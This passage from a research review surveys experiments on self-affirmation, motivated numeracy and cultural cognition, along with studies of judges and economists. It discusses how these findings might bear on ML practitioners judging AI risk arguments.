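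Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues also counts against agreeableness. Sixty-four students with strong views on abortion read a debate between an advocate of each side, then wrote about either an important or an unimportant value before rating the two advocates. Students generally preferred the advocate they agreed with, by 1.74 points on a nine-point scale without affirmation and by 1.00 with it. Most of the change came from affirmed students rating their own side's advocate lower. They rated the opposing advocate slightly higher, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. If affirmation had merely made students more agreeable, they would have rated both advocates higher.

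Joshua Correll's 2000 master's thesis, *Motivated Resistance to Counterattitudinal Arguments*, tested this directly by varying the quality of the arguments. Students judged arguments for and against higher tuition fees. Unaffirmed students rejected strong arguments against their own position as readily as weak ones. Affirmed students rated the strong opposing arguments more highly. Affirmation reduced bias only among students who considered the issue important, as expected if it works by relieving a threat.

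Correll, Steven Spencer and Mark Zanna published a self-affirmation experiment in 2004. *The Effect of Self-Affirmation in Nonthreatening Persuasion Domains* (Briñol, Petty and colleagues, 2007) describes its design. Students who opposed a fee increase watched a videotaped debate and rated each argument as they heard it. Both speakers mixed strong, moderate and weak arguments. Affirmed students who cared about fees responded more to the strength of an argument and less to whether they agreed with it. This is the most relevant result for expert judgement because it shows people becoming more discriminating, not just more accepting. But the sample was small, and the experiment measured only how students rated the arguments, not whether they changed their minds about fees.

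Among students who did not care much about fees, a slight trend went the other way, with affirmation seeming to make them less sensitive to argument quality. The difference could have been chance, so Briñol and colleagues investigated it using an advertisement for a mobile phone, a subject that threatened nobody. Students at a university in Madrid read either strong arguments for the phone (it was waterproof and used very little battery power) or weak ones (it had a clock and a two-digit password). The table gives their average ratings of the phone, with higher numbers more favourable.

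| Experiment | Strong arguments, not affirmed | Strong arguments, affirmed | Weak arguments, not affirmed | Weak arguments, affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation before reading (111 students) | 7.4 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Affirmation after reading (73 students) | 5.3 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

When affirmation came before the advertisement, the gap between strong and weak arguments shrank from 3.1 points to 1.8. When it came afterwards, the gap grew from 1.5 points to 2.5. Briñol and colleagues attribute both results to confidence. People who feel confident before reading see less need to examine new information closely, while people who gain confidence after reading rely more on the thoughts they already had. A third experiment, which gave 87 students only strong arguments, varied the timing directly and produced the same reversal.

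If these results hold for other subjects, affirmation could make readers fairer when they feel threatened but more careless when they don't. An ML practitioner who rejects an AI risk argument for ordinary technical reasons might examine the next one less closely after writing an affirmation essay about friendship. The results also make self-affirmation a weaker test for identity threat. Affirmation essays can evidently change opinions about a mobile phone without relieving any threat, so a change in a practitioner's opinion would not by itself show that threat had caused their resistance. Correll's pattern, in which affirmation raises ratings only for strong unwelcome arguments, would be better evidence.

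Feelings of connection to others, rather than confidence, may explain the effect. *Why does writing about important values reduce defensiveness?* (2008) found that people who wrote about an important value reported more love and connection to others. These feelings accounted for all of the reduction in defensiveness, while feelings directed at the self accounted for none of it. If that is right, the essay works by turning people's attention away from themselves, and the theory that it repairs a damaged self-image needs revising.

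### The size and timing of the effect

*The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015), a meta-analysis, combines 144 tests of self-affirmation with health messages and gives a more modest estimate than the founding studies. It reports a separate effect for each of three outcomes. The ranges in the table are 95 percent confidence intervals, which show roughly how precise each estimate is.

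| Outcome | Tests | Participants | Effect size d | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Changing behaviour | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

The effect most relevant to AI risk arguments is the 0.17 for accepting the message, which is small by the usual standard. The published statistics for the coffee drinkers at Stanford imply a d of about 2.2, roughly thirteen times as large. Small experiments often produce such exaggerated effects by chance, and exaggerated effects attract attention.

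Behaviour changed more than acceptance or intention, which is odd, since in theory people change their behaviour because they have accepted the message. This may be only because different experiments measured different outcomes. But the tests of behaviour were also the smallest, averaging about 59 participants, and small experiments are the most vulnerable to publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and of researchers not to submit the others. Tests of acceptance averaged about 100 participants. If the true effect is 0.17, an experiment of that size would get a statistically significant result only about one time in seven, so a literature of mostly significant results would be a reason for suspicion.

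Researchers have published some studies in which self-affirmation failed. Sherman and Hartson mention one health study in which affirmation did not increase acceptance of risk and another in which it did not affect intentions. They also describe an experiment on women and alcohol. A month later, affirmed heavy drinkers still thought they were at greater risk of breast cancer but had not cut down on drinking.

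A more recent meta-analysis, *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025), combined 129 tests from 67 articles and found small improvements in how people saw themselves (effect size 0.32) and in their general well-being (0.29). This supports the assumption that self-affirmation affects how people see themselves. The analysis didn't cover persuasion, so it doesn't show whether people then judge arguments any better.

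Timing may explain some of the failures. The founding studies seemed to show that affirmation worked equally well before or after the threat, since the coffee drinkers and the students who read the abortion debate were affirmed only after reading. *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (2010) disputes this with four experiments. Affirmation before threatening feedback reduced defensiveness, but affirmation afterwards helped only if people had not yet reached a defensive conclusion. The experiments also suggest that people often don't reach one until a question prompts them to. A coffee drinker might read that caffeine is dangerous and feel uneasy, but not decide whether she believes it until she answers a questionnaire. Affirmation can still help before the questionnaire, but not after she has decided the study was badly designed.

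### The political experiments that found almost nothing

The results of Cohen and colleagues encouraged political scientists to try using self-affirmation to reduce partisan bias. Eight research teams later gathered 11 experiments, some unpublished, and analysed them all the same way. The experiments measured political attitudes, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracy theories, dislike of the other party and trust in news sources. None of the 11 gave results consistent with the theory.

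The teams looked for an extra effect on the people whom the theory identifies as threatened, such as strong partisans or those who would find a particular fact unwelcome, because they did not expect affirmation to affect everyone. With every outcome placed on a scale from 0 to 1, the combined estimate of that extra effect was 0.00, with a range from −0.011 to 0.006, or at most about 1 percent of the scale in either direction. The average covers very different outcomes, so it could hide a real effect on one of them, but nothing suggests that there was a large effect that earlier studies measured badly because their samples were small.

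Three of the 11 experiments, by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, studied misperceptions, meaning beliefs that the available facts contradict. These are among the closest of the 11 to reading an AI risk argument, because the experimenters varied the information participants received separately from whether they affirmed a value. In two of the experiments, some participants received information and others received none, while in the third everyone received one of two versions. Among people who received information, those who had affirmed a value did not hold clearly more accurate beliefs than those who hadn't, even in the groups with the most reason to resist the information.

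One explanation for the failures is that many of these experiments didn't threaten participants enough. Five of the eight teams gave participants no new information. They affirmed people and then asked for their opinions, on the theory that an affirmed person might give more weight to unwelcome facts they already knew. The affirmation essay can't make anyone less defensive about a message they never received. The teams reply that for a strong partisan, a question about the other party is threatening enough. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the threat. The low-threat explanation also doesn't fit Nyhan and Reifler's experiments very well.

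Another possibility is that the exercise did not affect people's partisan identity. Writing about a sense of humour may reassure someone that they are a worthwhile person without making it any safer to disagree with their friends. On Kahan's account, people protect their standing in a group, and a private essay does not help them do that. A health warning mainly threatens the individual who smokes or drinks, so this would explain why affirmation works better on health than on politics. The explanation fits less well with the students who changed their minds about capital punishment, though they had first been told they had a rare talent for understanding other people.

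In earlier work, Cohen and five colleagues (2007) found that affirmation made partisans fairer towards a critical report only when the experimenters had drawn attention to political identity. It made no such difference when the experimenters had emphasised being rational. But some participants in the comparison group had written about a time they failed to live up to an important value, which is itself threatening. That essay may have made them less fair, which would account for part of affirmation's apparent benefit.

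Publication bias is the simplest explanation. The earlier political studies mostly had small samples and found effects under conditions that differed from one study to the next, as one would expect if researchers were picking patterns out of noise. The collection of 11 experiments has the opposite bias, because its organiser asked colleagues in 2018 for unpublished studies, whatever the results, and unpublished studies include more failures than successes. The truth may lie between the two sets of studies, but the later collection is the better guide for political beliefs because its samples were larger (one experiment had 3,799 participants).

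The essay may also have failed to affirm anyone. Researchers seldom check, because asking people how good they feel about themselves could produce that feeling. A null result could therefore mean either that the theory was wrong or that the essay didn't work in that experiment. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by preregistering their experiments (publishing the planned analysis before collecting any data) and by varying the threat as well as the affirmation.

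### Applying the results to ML practitioners

No one appears to have published an experiment that affirmed AI researchers before giving them an AI risk argument. Most participants in the founding studies were undergraduates, many at Stanford. Sherman and Hartson describe a successful study with smokers at a British factory, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to students, but those smokers were reading a leaflet about cancer, not judging a claim in their own field of expertise. An ML practitioner can find real faults in an AI risk argument as well as invent excuses for rejecting it.

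Choosing which value to affirm would also be harder. Jessop, Sparks and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a warning about an unhealthy habit mainly threatens people's sense of competence, so affirming their morality should work better than affirming their competence. An AI risk argument can threaten both competence and morality. Writing about scientific integrity or helping humanity would be too closely related to the dispute. A sense of humour or a love of music would be safer, if the practitioner really cared about it.

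Many practitioners first heard the arguments years ago and have had time to reach any defensive conclusion they were going to reach. Given the timing results, affirming them now may be too late for those arguments, though it could still help with a new one. Affirmation can work on people with long-held opinions, since the students with strong views on capital punishment had held them before they read the report. The setting matters too. A practitioner who treats the argument as a technical problem may resemble Cohen's participants who were thinking about rationality, in which case affirmation would probably do little. It might do more for someone who has just heard a philosopher call the profession reckless.

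Self-affirmation may work less well on practitioners who know the technique. Sherman (2009), in *Affirmed yet unaware*, proposes that affirmation may lose some of its effect when people are aware of how it influences them, and Sherman and Hartson report that greater awareness does weaken it. An engineer asked to write about friendship before a talk on human extinction may well wonder what the exercise is for. A speaker could instead build the affirmation into the wording of the message, but that is a different method and needs its own evidence.

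Even if the self-affirmation exercise worked perfectly, it would convert few sceptics, because a good argument, fairly weighed, would raise the estimate of someone who starts at 1 percent to only about 3 percent. An experiment that asked practitioners only whether they now believed in the danger could miss this change, and detecting an average effect as small as 0.17 would take far more participants than the original studies had.

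A better experiment would follow Correll and ask practitioners to rate strong and weak arguments on both sides. If identity threat causes some of the rejection, sceptics who complete a self-affirmation exercise should rate strong arguments for AI risk higher than other sceptics do, but rate weak ones no higher. The same exercise should make people who already accept AI risk more receptive to strong evidence that AI is safe and perhaps, like the students who read the abortion debate, more critical of the advocates they agree with.

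## Cultural cognition experiments

Cultural cognition researchers compare people who hold different values, often to see whether they draw different conclusions from the same evidence. One of their claims is that people who are better with numbers are more polarised on disputed risks. If true, this would be awkward for ML practitioners, who are far better with numbers than most people. Surveys give the claim some support, but other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the experiment that made it famous.

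### Measuring worldviews

Kahan's scales consist of statements that people agree or disagree with. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) used 13 statements to place people between hierarchy and egalitarianism, and 17 to place them between individualism and communitarianism. People score higher on individualism if they agree that successful business people may enjoy their wealth as they like, and higher on hierarchy if they agree that criminals and welfare cheats get the breaks while ordinary citizens pay. Researchers reverse the scores for statements that express egalitarian or communitarian views before combining the answers.

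Two scales separate people whom a single left–right scale would group together. A hierarchical communitarian wants firm ranks in society and strong duties to others, enforced by government if necessary. A hierarchical individualist also wants the ranks but prefers that the government leave people alone. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues write in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that disputes about environmental and technological risks mostly set hierarchical individualists against egalitarian communitarians. Hierarchical individualists lean Republican and egalitarian communitarians lean Democratic, but people with strong worldviews are often not especially partisan.

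Some of the statements on the cultural cognition scales are close to political opinions. A person who resents welfare cheats could be expected to dislike gun control too, even if group loyalty produced neither attitude. The scales are therefore more useful for identifying who disagrees about a risk than for explaining why.

### Science literacy and concern about climate change

In 2012, Kahan and six colleagues published *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. They tested 1,540 American adults on basic scientific facts and on numeracy, the ability to reason with quantities, then asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. If people disagree about the climate because many don't understand the science, those with higher scores should be more worried and agree with one another more.

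Overall, people who scored higher on science knowledge and numeracy were very slightly less concerned. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians and less among hierarchical individualists, so the two groups were furthest apart among the highest scorers. The same study found that the gap over nuclear power widened in a similar way.

Kahan argues that ordinary citizens have much to lose by disagreeing with their group about the climate and little to gain from being right, since one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on global temperatures. People with scientific training have the same incentive and are better at finding evidence to support their group's position.

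A survey cannot show that people use their skill in this way. People who know a lot of science may also read more about the climate, possibly in newspapers that match their politics, and may know better than others what their own side thinks. To separate these possibilities, Kahan needed to give everyone the same evidence and ask a question with a right answer.

### The motivated numeracy task

In spring 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave a nationally diverse sample of 1,111 American adults a nine-question numeracy test and one problem about an invented experiment. For some participants, the experiment tested a new skin cream. These participants read that rashes sometimes get better or worse on their own, and saw how many patients had improved or worsened after two weeks with and without the cream. The first two columns of figures below show what participants saw, and the other two show the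 calculation they needed to do.

| Patients | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. Many people answer this kind of question by comparing two of the raw counts. They may conclude that the cream works because 223 users got better and only 75 got worse, but most of the untreated patients got better too. Or they may compare the 223 people who got better with the cream to the 107 who got better without it. But more than twice as many people used the cream, so more of them would have gotten better even if it did nothing.

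Dividing the number of patients who got better by the total in each group gives the right answer. About 75 percent of cream users got better, compared with about 84 percent of those who didn't use it, so cream users were more likely to get worse. The ratios lead to the same conclusion, since about three patients got better for every one who got worse with the cream, compared with about five without it.

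Kahan's team chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would mislead. They also gave some participants the same table with the two column headings swapped, so the cream looked harmful at a glance even though the proportions showed that it helped.

The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a problem about gun control. The invented study now compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't.

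| Cities | Crime went up | Crime went down | Total | Share where crime went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 | 298 | 25.2% |
| Did not ban them | 107 | 21 | 128 | 16.4% |

This table favours the ban, because crime went down in about 25 percent of the cities with a ban and only 16 percent of the cities without one. At a glance, though, the ban looks like a failure, because crime went up in 223 of the cities that had one. Again, some participants saw the headings swapped, so the ban looked successful at a glance but the proportions counted against it.

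The task has a correct answer because it depends on which of these percentages is larger. That is an advantage over asking people whether they find an argument convincing, since reasonable people can disagree about how far a study should change their minds about gun control.

### What Kahan's team found

Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong, which is worse than chance. In the skin-cream version, numeracy helped and participants' politics made no difference. Three-quarters of the people who answered seven or more numeracy questions correctly solved that version, but only 57 percent of equally numerate people solved the gun-control version.

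The researchers then used a statistical model to compare clearly liberal Democrats with clearly conservative Republicans. Among people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics it contradicted. Among people who answered three correctly, the gap was 25 points. Polarisation was therefore 20 points greater in the more numerate group, with a margin of error of 16 points either way.

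The extra polarisation arose because numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer was welcome. When the table showed that the ban reduced crime, highly numerate liberals were 32 percentage points more likely to see this than less numerate liberals. When it showed that the ban increased crime, their advantage was only 11 points, which could have been chance. Among conservatives, the advantage was 21 points when the table showed that the ban increased crime and 3 points when it showed a reduction. Kahan and colleagues used ordinary questions about party and ideology for this analysis, but report that the pattern was stronger with the worldview scales.

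These estimates are imprecise. Only about a tenth of the sample, roughly 110 people, got seven or more numeracy questions right, and they were divided among four versions of the problem. The 11-point advantage for liberals has a margin of error of 20 points, so numeracy could have helped them nearly as much with the unwelcome answer as with the welcome one. Participants with average political views did 26 points better when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. Kahan's team suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban to fail. If so, both expectations and loyalties influenced people's answers, and the problem of prior beliefs applies here too.

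### Attempts to reproduce the result

Most of the larger studies have reproduced the finding that people read the table more accurately when the answer suits their politics. Few have found that this bias is greater among people who are good with numbers, which is what "motivated numeracy" properly means.

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported an early failure to find the effect in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*. They gave 76 Brown University undergraduates nine problems each, some about politically charged subjects such as gun control and affirmative action. The students did better when the answer fitted their beliefs, but the more numerate students were no more biased than the rest. Only 1 percent of the students called themselves conservative, and the main analysis included only 55 of the 76. Ballarini and Sloman acknowledged that their sample might have been too small to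 detect the effect.

Kahan objected to their calling the result a failure to replicate. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) reproduces an email in which he told them that their study differed from his in size and in how much participants varied in numeracy and politics. Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's website, explained why giving each student several problems did not make up for having so few students. The extra problems gave a better estimate of how the problems differed from one another, but comparing more and less numerate people, or liberals and conservatives, requires more people. Kahan and Ellen Peters, another of the original researchers, then repeated the experiment with 1,596 participants and reported finding the effect again.

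The criticism of Ballarini and Sloman was fair, but it does not apply to the larger studies that followed. Persson and four colleagues recruited about 3,000 people for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). They found no general tendency for the effect of politics to increase with numeracy, according to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024).

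Connor and colleagues tried the task in Western Europe, mostly with British participants. They replaced gun control with a strict new immigration policy that might increase or decrease radicalisation among recent immigrants. Worldview, on both of Kahan's scales, affected how the 746 participants read the immigration table. Connor and colleagues describe this as reproducing the motivated numeracy effect, but did not find greater polarisation among the highly numerate.

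Their null result on numeracy is weaker than it might have been. They ran out of money before recruiting the 1,600 people they had planned. Participants averaged 5.4 out of 7 on the numeracy test, which left little room to tell good reasoners from excellent ones. Everyone also spent ten minutes researching the topic online before seeing the problem, which may have changed how they approached it. Still, the extra polarisation the researchers were looking for was so close to zero that a somewhat larger sample would probably not have revealed it.

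Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed their study, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, to answer Kahan's objections. They used 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel randomly sampled to represent the US population, after checking with one of the original researchers that it would be representative enough. Each participant saw the original numbers in a problem about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

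Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the subject of the original experiment, the bias was larger among people with below-average numeracy (19 points) than among the others (2 points), though this difference could have been due to chance.

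The political bias in this study was still 8 points after Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what participants already believed about the policy. This is some of the better evidence that identity affects how people read data, since prior beliefs often explain such results. It is not conclusive, because a survey question measures beliefs only roughly, and the part it doesn't measure could still influence the answers.

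Researchers disagree about how to count the other replications. In 2020, Connor and colleagues listed four successes, including one by Kahan and Peters and one by an Australian team that used climate change as the disputed topic. In 2023, Stagnaro and colleagues counted only the Australian study as a clear independent replication. They also counted six failures and three mixed results, one of which was the study by Persson's team. Some of the failures had large samples, and the study by Stagnaro and colleagues was the best suited to detecting any effect. Numeracy therefore seems unlikely to worsen political bias in general, although it may do so for some topics or populations.

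### Newer variations on the task

Yu and Opfer gave the task to 1,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They also found no link between numeracy and political bias. But when they grouped participants by what they had expected the data to show instead of by politics, the more numerate people fit their answers more closely to their expectations. This also happened with the skin cream. Since a person's opinion of an imaginary skin cream doesn't affect their standing with friends, the finding suggests that skill may help people defend an existing belief whether or not it matters to their identity.

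The result needs to be replicated, since Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis in advance. Their sample was also poorly suited to testing political identity, because participants' politics only weakly predicted what they thought gun control would do (a correlation of 0.24).

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tried to reduce the bias by making the problem easier. Participants used invented data to judge whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for Islamic extremism. They first solved the problem unaided, and were more accurate when the answer fitted their ideology. When they saw it again, explaining the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Ballarini and Sloman had found something similar in their small sample. Highly numerate students showed almost no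 bias if they first had to choose between written interpretations of the data, one of which made the right comparison.

People seem to rely on their politics most when working out the answer takes effort. An AI risk argument takes a lot of effort to evaluate, and nobody can reduce it to two percentages. But a speaker can set out each step so that listeners don't have to reconstruct it, which may help by reducing that effort, whether or not it reassures them.

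A politically divisive subject can also fail to produce bias on this task. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire and three colleagues, 2022), 1,114 people read similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every one.

### Motivation to reason without motivated reasoning

Even if the numeracy effect were real, it might not be evidence of the kind of bias Kahan had in mind. The philosophers Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre argue this in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* by going through his explanation of the experiment step by step.

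At first glance, the gun control table above seems to show that the ban increased crime. A liberal who dislikes that answer may look again and do the calculation, and one who is good with numbers will find that the ban reduced crime. A conservative who welcomes the first answer may stop there. If all participants behave like this, the highly numerate will be more polarised than the rest, because only they get the right answer when they look again.

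Kahan uses "motivated reasoning" to mean giving evidence more or less weight because of one's identity. Neither person in the example does this. The liberal calculates correctly and the conservative doesn't calculate, so identity affects whether they reason but doesn't distort their reasoning. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that if the numeracy effect arises this way, it does not support the theory that people protect their identities by misjudging evidence.

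Highly numerate people did the calculation for the skin cream problem, where no answer threatened them, so the absence of a threat cannot fully explain why they skipped it for the gun control problem. Perhaps they were afraid of what they would find, which would be a motive for not reasoning and is different from reasoning badly.

Someone who checks only unwelcome results will end up with a biased collection of beliefs, even if every check is flawless. For example, an ML practitioner might go through an alarming safety evaluation line by line and find a real error, but accept a reassuring evaluation after reading only the abstract. Colleagues would find the criticism sound, and could detect the bias only by comparing how carefully the practitioner had read the two evaluations. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, in which people search selectively for reasons, covers this behaviour, but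 Kahan's narrower definition does not.

### Whether AI risk has become a badge of identity

Cultural cognition does not apply to every risk. According to Kahan and colleagues, people protect their identities in this way only when opposing beliefs about a fact have become symbols of membership in competing groups, which is rare. Americans do not divide along political lines, for example, over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones cause cancer. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement on a wide range of contentious scientific issues, and found that people who reasoned better generally held more pro-science beliefs.

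The available evidence suggests that AI had not become such a symbol for the American public by 2025. That year, Walter and colleagues reported that Americans' opinions of AI scientists were far less tied to political ideology than their opinions of climate scientists. If the public had divided politically over AI as it has over the climate, liberals and conservatives would probably differ more in their opinions of AI scientists.

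Liberals and conservatives could think equally well of AI scientists and still disagree about whether AI might cause human extinction, because AI scientists themselves disagree about catastrophe. Someone who distrusts AI scientists could be distrusting Bengio's warnings or LeCun's reassurances. Most climate scientists, by contrast, agree that people are warming the planet, so trusting them and accepting the danger tend to go together.

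Public opinion could also change quickly. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre give the example of scepticism about COVID-19 vaccines, which became a mark of identity in some conservative American groups during the pandemic, although the vaccines had not existed a year earlier. Kahan's team think facts can acquire this kind of meaning by accident or because somebody benefits from creating it. Views on AI risk could become marks of identity too if one party made restrictions on AI part of its programme and the other made opposing them a test of loyalty.

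Views on AI risk could be part of ML practitioners' group identity even if they aren't part of the public's. "Doomer" and "accelerationist" name camps in a dispute about technology, and a person in either camp could vote for either party. An engineer who finds an AI risk argument persuasive has a social reason to resist it if people in the lab use "doomer" as an insult. In a group founded to prevent AI catastrophe, the insult may be "accelerationist", and a researcher who begins to doubt the danger also has a social reason to resist those doubts.

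If practitioners' views on AI risk were unrelated to Kahan's worldview scales, that would be evidence against a political explanation but not against a professional one. To test the professional explanation, a researcher would have to ask practitioners which camp their friends and close colleagues belong to, and whether they would lose those people's respect by changing sides. The researcher would also need a different task, since most ML practitioners would solve the skin cream problem in seconds. Practitioners might instead review a safety evaluation with a subtle statistical error, which makes AI look more dangerous in one version and less dangerous in the other. If identity affects whom practitioners believe, each camp should find the error more often when the result is unwelcome.

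Kahan's theory also assumes that people suffer almost no consequences for being wrong, which is less true of ML practitioners than of ordinary citizens. An engineer who decides what tests a model must pass before release could suffer professionally for a careless judgment. But few engineers can do much on their own to change the long-run chance of a catastrophe, so they may have as little reason as anyone to resist their colleagues' opinion about it. Kahan's study of judges suggests that legal training protects them from bias on legal questions, and technical training could do the same for practitioners on questions within their own field.

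## Studies of professionals judging risks in their own field

Most experiments on defensive reasoning have tested students or the general public on subjects they had no training in. Professionals might do better in their own field because they know which facts matter, or worse because they have more at stake and can think of more excuses. Researchers have tested this directly in experiments on judges and economists. Surveys of toxicologists, nuclear scientists and engineers show that experts' views of a risk vary with where they work or what they studied, but these results are harder to interpret because people choose their jobs and subjects partly based on what they already believe.

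### Judges and lawyers

Researchers often test for judicial bias by comparing the rulings of liberal and conservative judges. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, argue that this method can exaggerate the bias, because people seldom go to court when they can predict the result. If judges of every political persuasion agreed about 99.99 percent of disputes, the parties would settle those disputes themselves. A researcher who studied only the remaining cases would find judges deeply divided.

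Kahan's team therefore ran an experiment in which they gave the same two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and told them all to rule as judges. In one problem, a group had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against depositing "junk" or "debris". Half of them read that aid workers had left the water for migrants entering the country illegally. The other half read that construction workers had left it for themselves while building a border fence.

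In the other problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information by warning a family-planning centre that a job applicant secretly belonged to the opposing side of the abortion debate. The centre supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other. The officer said he didn't know the leak was a crime, and participants had to decide whether his ignorance was a defence.

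Who left the water has no bearing on whether a container is debris, so views on immigration should not affect the ruling, but they did among the public. Among hierarchical individualists, 77 percent found a violation when aid workers had left the containers, compared with 41 percent when fence builders had. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52 percent for aid workers and 74 percent for fence builders. The table shows how much more likely each type of participant was to find a violation when that ruling suited their cultural group than when it didn't, averaged over both problems.

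| Participants | Difference in percentage points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | 6 |
| Law students | 12 | 14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | 14 |
| Judges | −5 | 12 |

Judges and lawyers showed no sign of the bias that affected the public. They also mostly agreed with one another, and clear majorities decided that the containers were not debris and that the officer had broken the law. But the study can't rule out a small bias. The judges' results were about 20 times more probable if the judges had no bias than if they had a bias of 10 points, but only 2.7 times more probable than if the bias was 5 points. Law students may have been about half as biased as the public, though that estimate is imprecise.

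When the same participants rated the seriousness of risks such as global warming and legal marijuana, judges and lawyers divided along cultural lines much as the public did. Kahan's team conclude that legal training protects people from identity-protective cognition only when they are reasoning about law.

The evidence for that limit is weaker than the evidence for the protection. The legal problems tested whether judges would change a ruling for an irrelevant reason, while the risk questions only asked for opinions. Judges who disagree about global warming may have read different things or trusted different people. A fair comparison would require giving judges a piece of climate evidence and varying only what it implied for their cultural group.

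Kahan's team explain the judges' resistance with the scholar Howard Margolis's theory that experts learn to recognise patterns. A strong chess player, for example, sees at a glance which positions are promising. Recognition also guides the search for evidence, so a doctor who doesn't think of a likely disease may never order the tests for it. Lawyers similarly learn which features of a case matter, which draws their attention away from the features that divide the public. On Margolis's account, experts keep this ability accurate by reviewing their successes and failures.

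Selection could explain some of the difference between law students and judges, because the study compared different people instead of following students into practice. Even-handed people may be more likely to become judges, or students who can't set their politics aside may be more likely to leave the law. But practising lawyers also resisted the bias, and lawyers aren't selected for neutrality, so training is still the more natural explanation.

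For ML practitioners, a bigger limitation is that neither case threatened the judges' professional identity. The cases involved immigration and abortion, which matter to people's cultural identities, but no ruling implied that the legal profession was incompetent or harmful. An AI risk argument can imply this about the machine learning profession. A closer equivalent would be a case in which judges decide whether people can sue judges for their mistakes.

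### Economists

Economists can also feel that a finding betrays their profession. David Card found that raising the minimum wage had only a minor effect on employment, and later stayed away from the subject partly because he had lost friends over the work. He told an interviewer that some of them thought he and his co-author had been "traitors to the cause of economics as a whole". *Who said or what said?* (Javdani and Chang, 2023) quotes the interview as one sign that ideology influences economists, and tests the idea on 2,425 economists in 19 countries.

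The economists rated their agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Most of the statements came from prominent mainstream economists, but the names that participants saw varied at random. Some saw a mainstream author and others saw an author outside or further from the mainstream. For example, one statement about the obstacles facing women in economics carried the name of either Carmen Reinhart, a mainstream economist, or Diane Elson, a left-leaning economist and sociologist. A separate group saw no names.

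The economists' average rating was 3.6 with mainstream names attached, 0.26 points lower with less mainstream names (an effect size of about 0.22), and 0.41 points lower with no names (about 0.35). Yet 82 percent of them said that people should reject a claim only on the basis of its content. Specialist knowledge did not seem to reduce the effect. Javdani and Chang's 2019 working paper reports that changing or removing the names affected experts and non-experts in the relevant area similarly.

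Although these results seem to contradict the study of judges, the two may be compatible, because an author's name can be evidence in a way that a defendant's politics cannot. Many of the statements were complicated and open to interpretation, so an economist who wasn't sure about one could reasonably give some weight to a respected colleague having made it, as Bayes' rule allows. The economists may therefore have been wrong about how they judge arguments, but not defensive in judging them.

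Javdani and Chang reply that if the only difference were that mainstream authors are more credible, the names should have affected all economists equally. Instead, replacing a mainstream name with a less mainstream one lowered agreement by 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and by 0.36 among those on the far right. The replacement authors were often to the left of the originals, so ideological bias would produce this pattern. But economists with different views also have different reasons to trust an author. Someone who has concluded that Marxist economics is mistaken will expect a Marxist to be wrong more often, and may have reached that conclusion fairly.

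Removing the name lowered agreement more than replacing it did, which also fits poorly with the ideological explanation. If economists had mainly been reacting against their opponents, an opponent's name should have lowered agreement more than no name, but it did so only among macroeconomists. Most economists seem to have been influenced more by the prestige of mainstream authors than by dislike of non-mainstream ones. However, the researchers had told the group without names that the names were left out so they would judge the statements by content alone, which could have made them more critical.

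The result that most resembles identity threat came from a statement that was especially critical of mainstream economics and raised the issue of its ideological bias. Changing the author lowered agreement by around half a standard deviation, more than for any other statement. Economists may have found the criticism harder to take from an outsider. But criticism from an insider is also better evidence, because a mainstream economist has less reason to attack mainstream economics unless the criticism is true.

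Replacing Reinhart's name with Elson's on the statement about women in economics lowered men's agreement by 0.175 points but barely changed women's. Javdani and Chang suggest that women put ideology aside because the issue affected them personally. A simpler possibility is that women could check the statement against their own experience, so they had little need to rely on the author's name.

Changing the name shifted the responses of economists who had studied economics or business as undergraduates by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It had no reliable effect on those who had studied other subjects, such as law, history or sociology. Studying economics might make people more ideological, but Javdani and Chang acknowledge that people who choose to study it may already differ from those who don't.

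### Toxicologists, nuclear scientists and engineers

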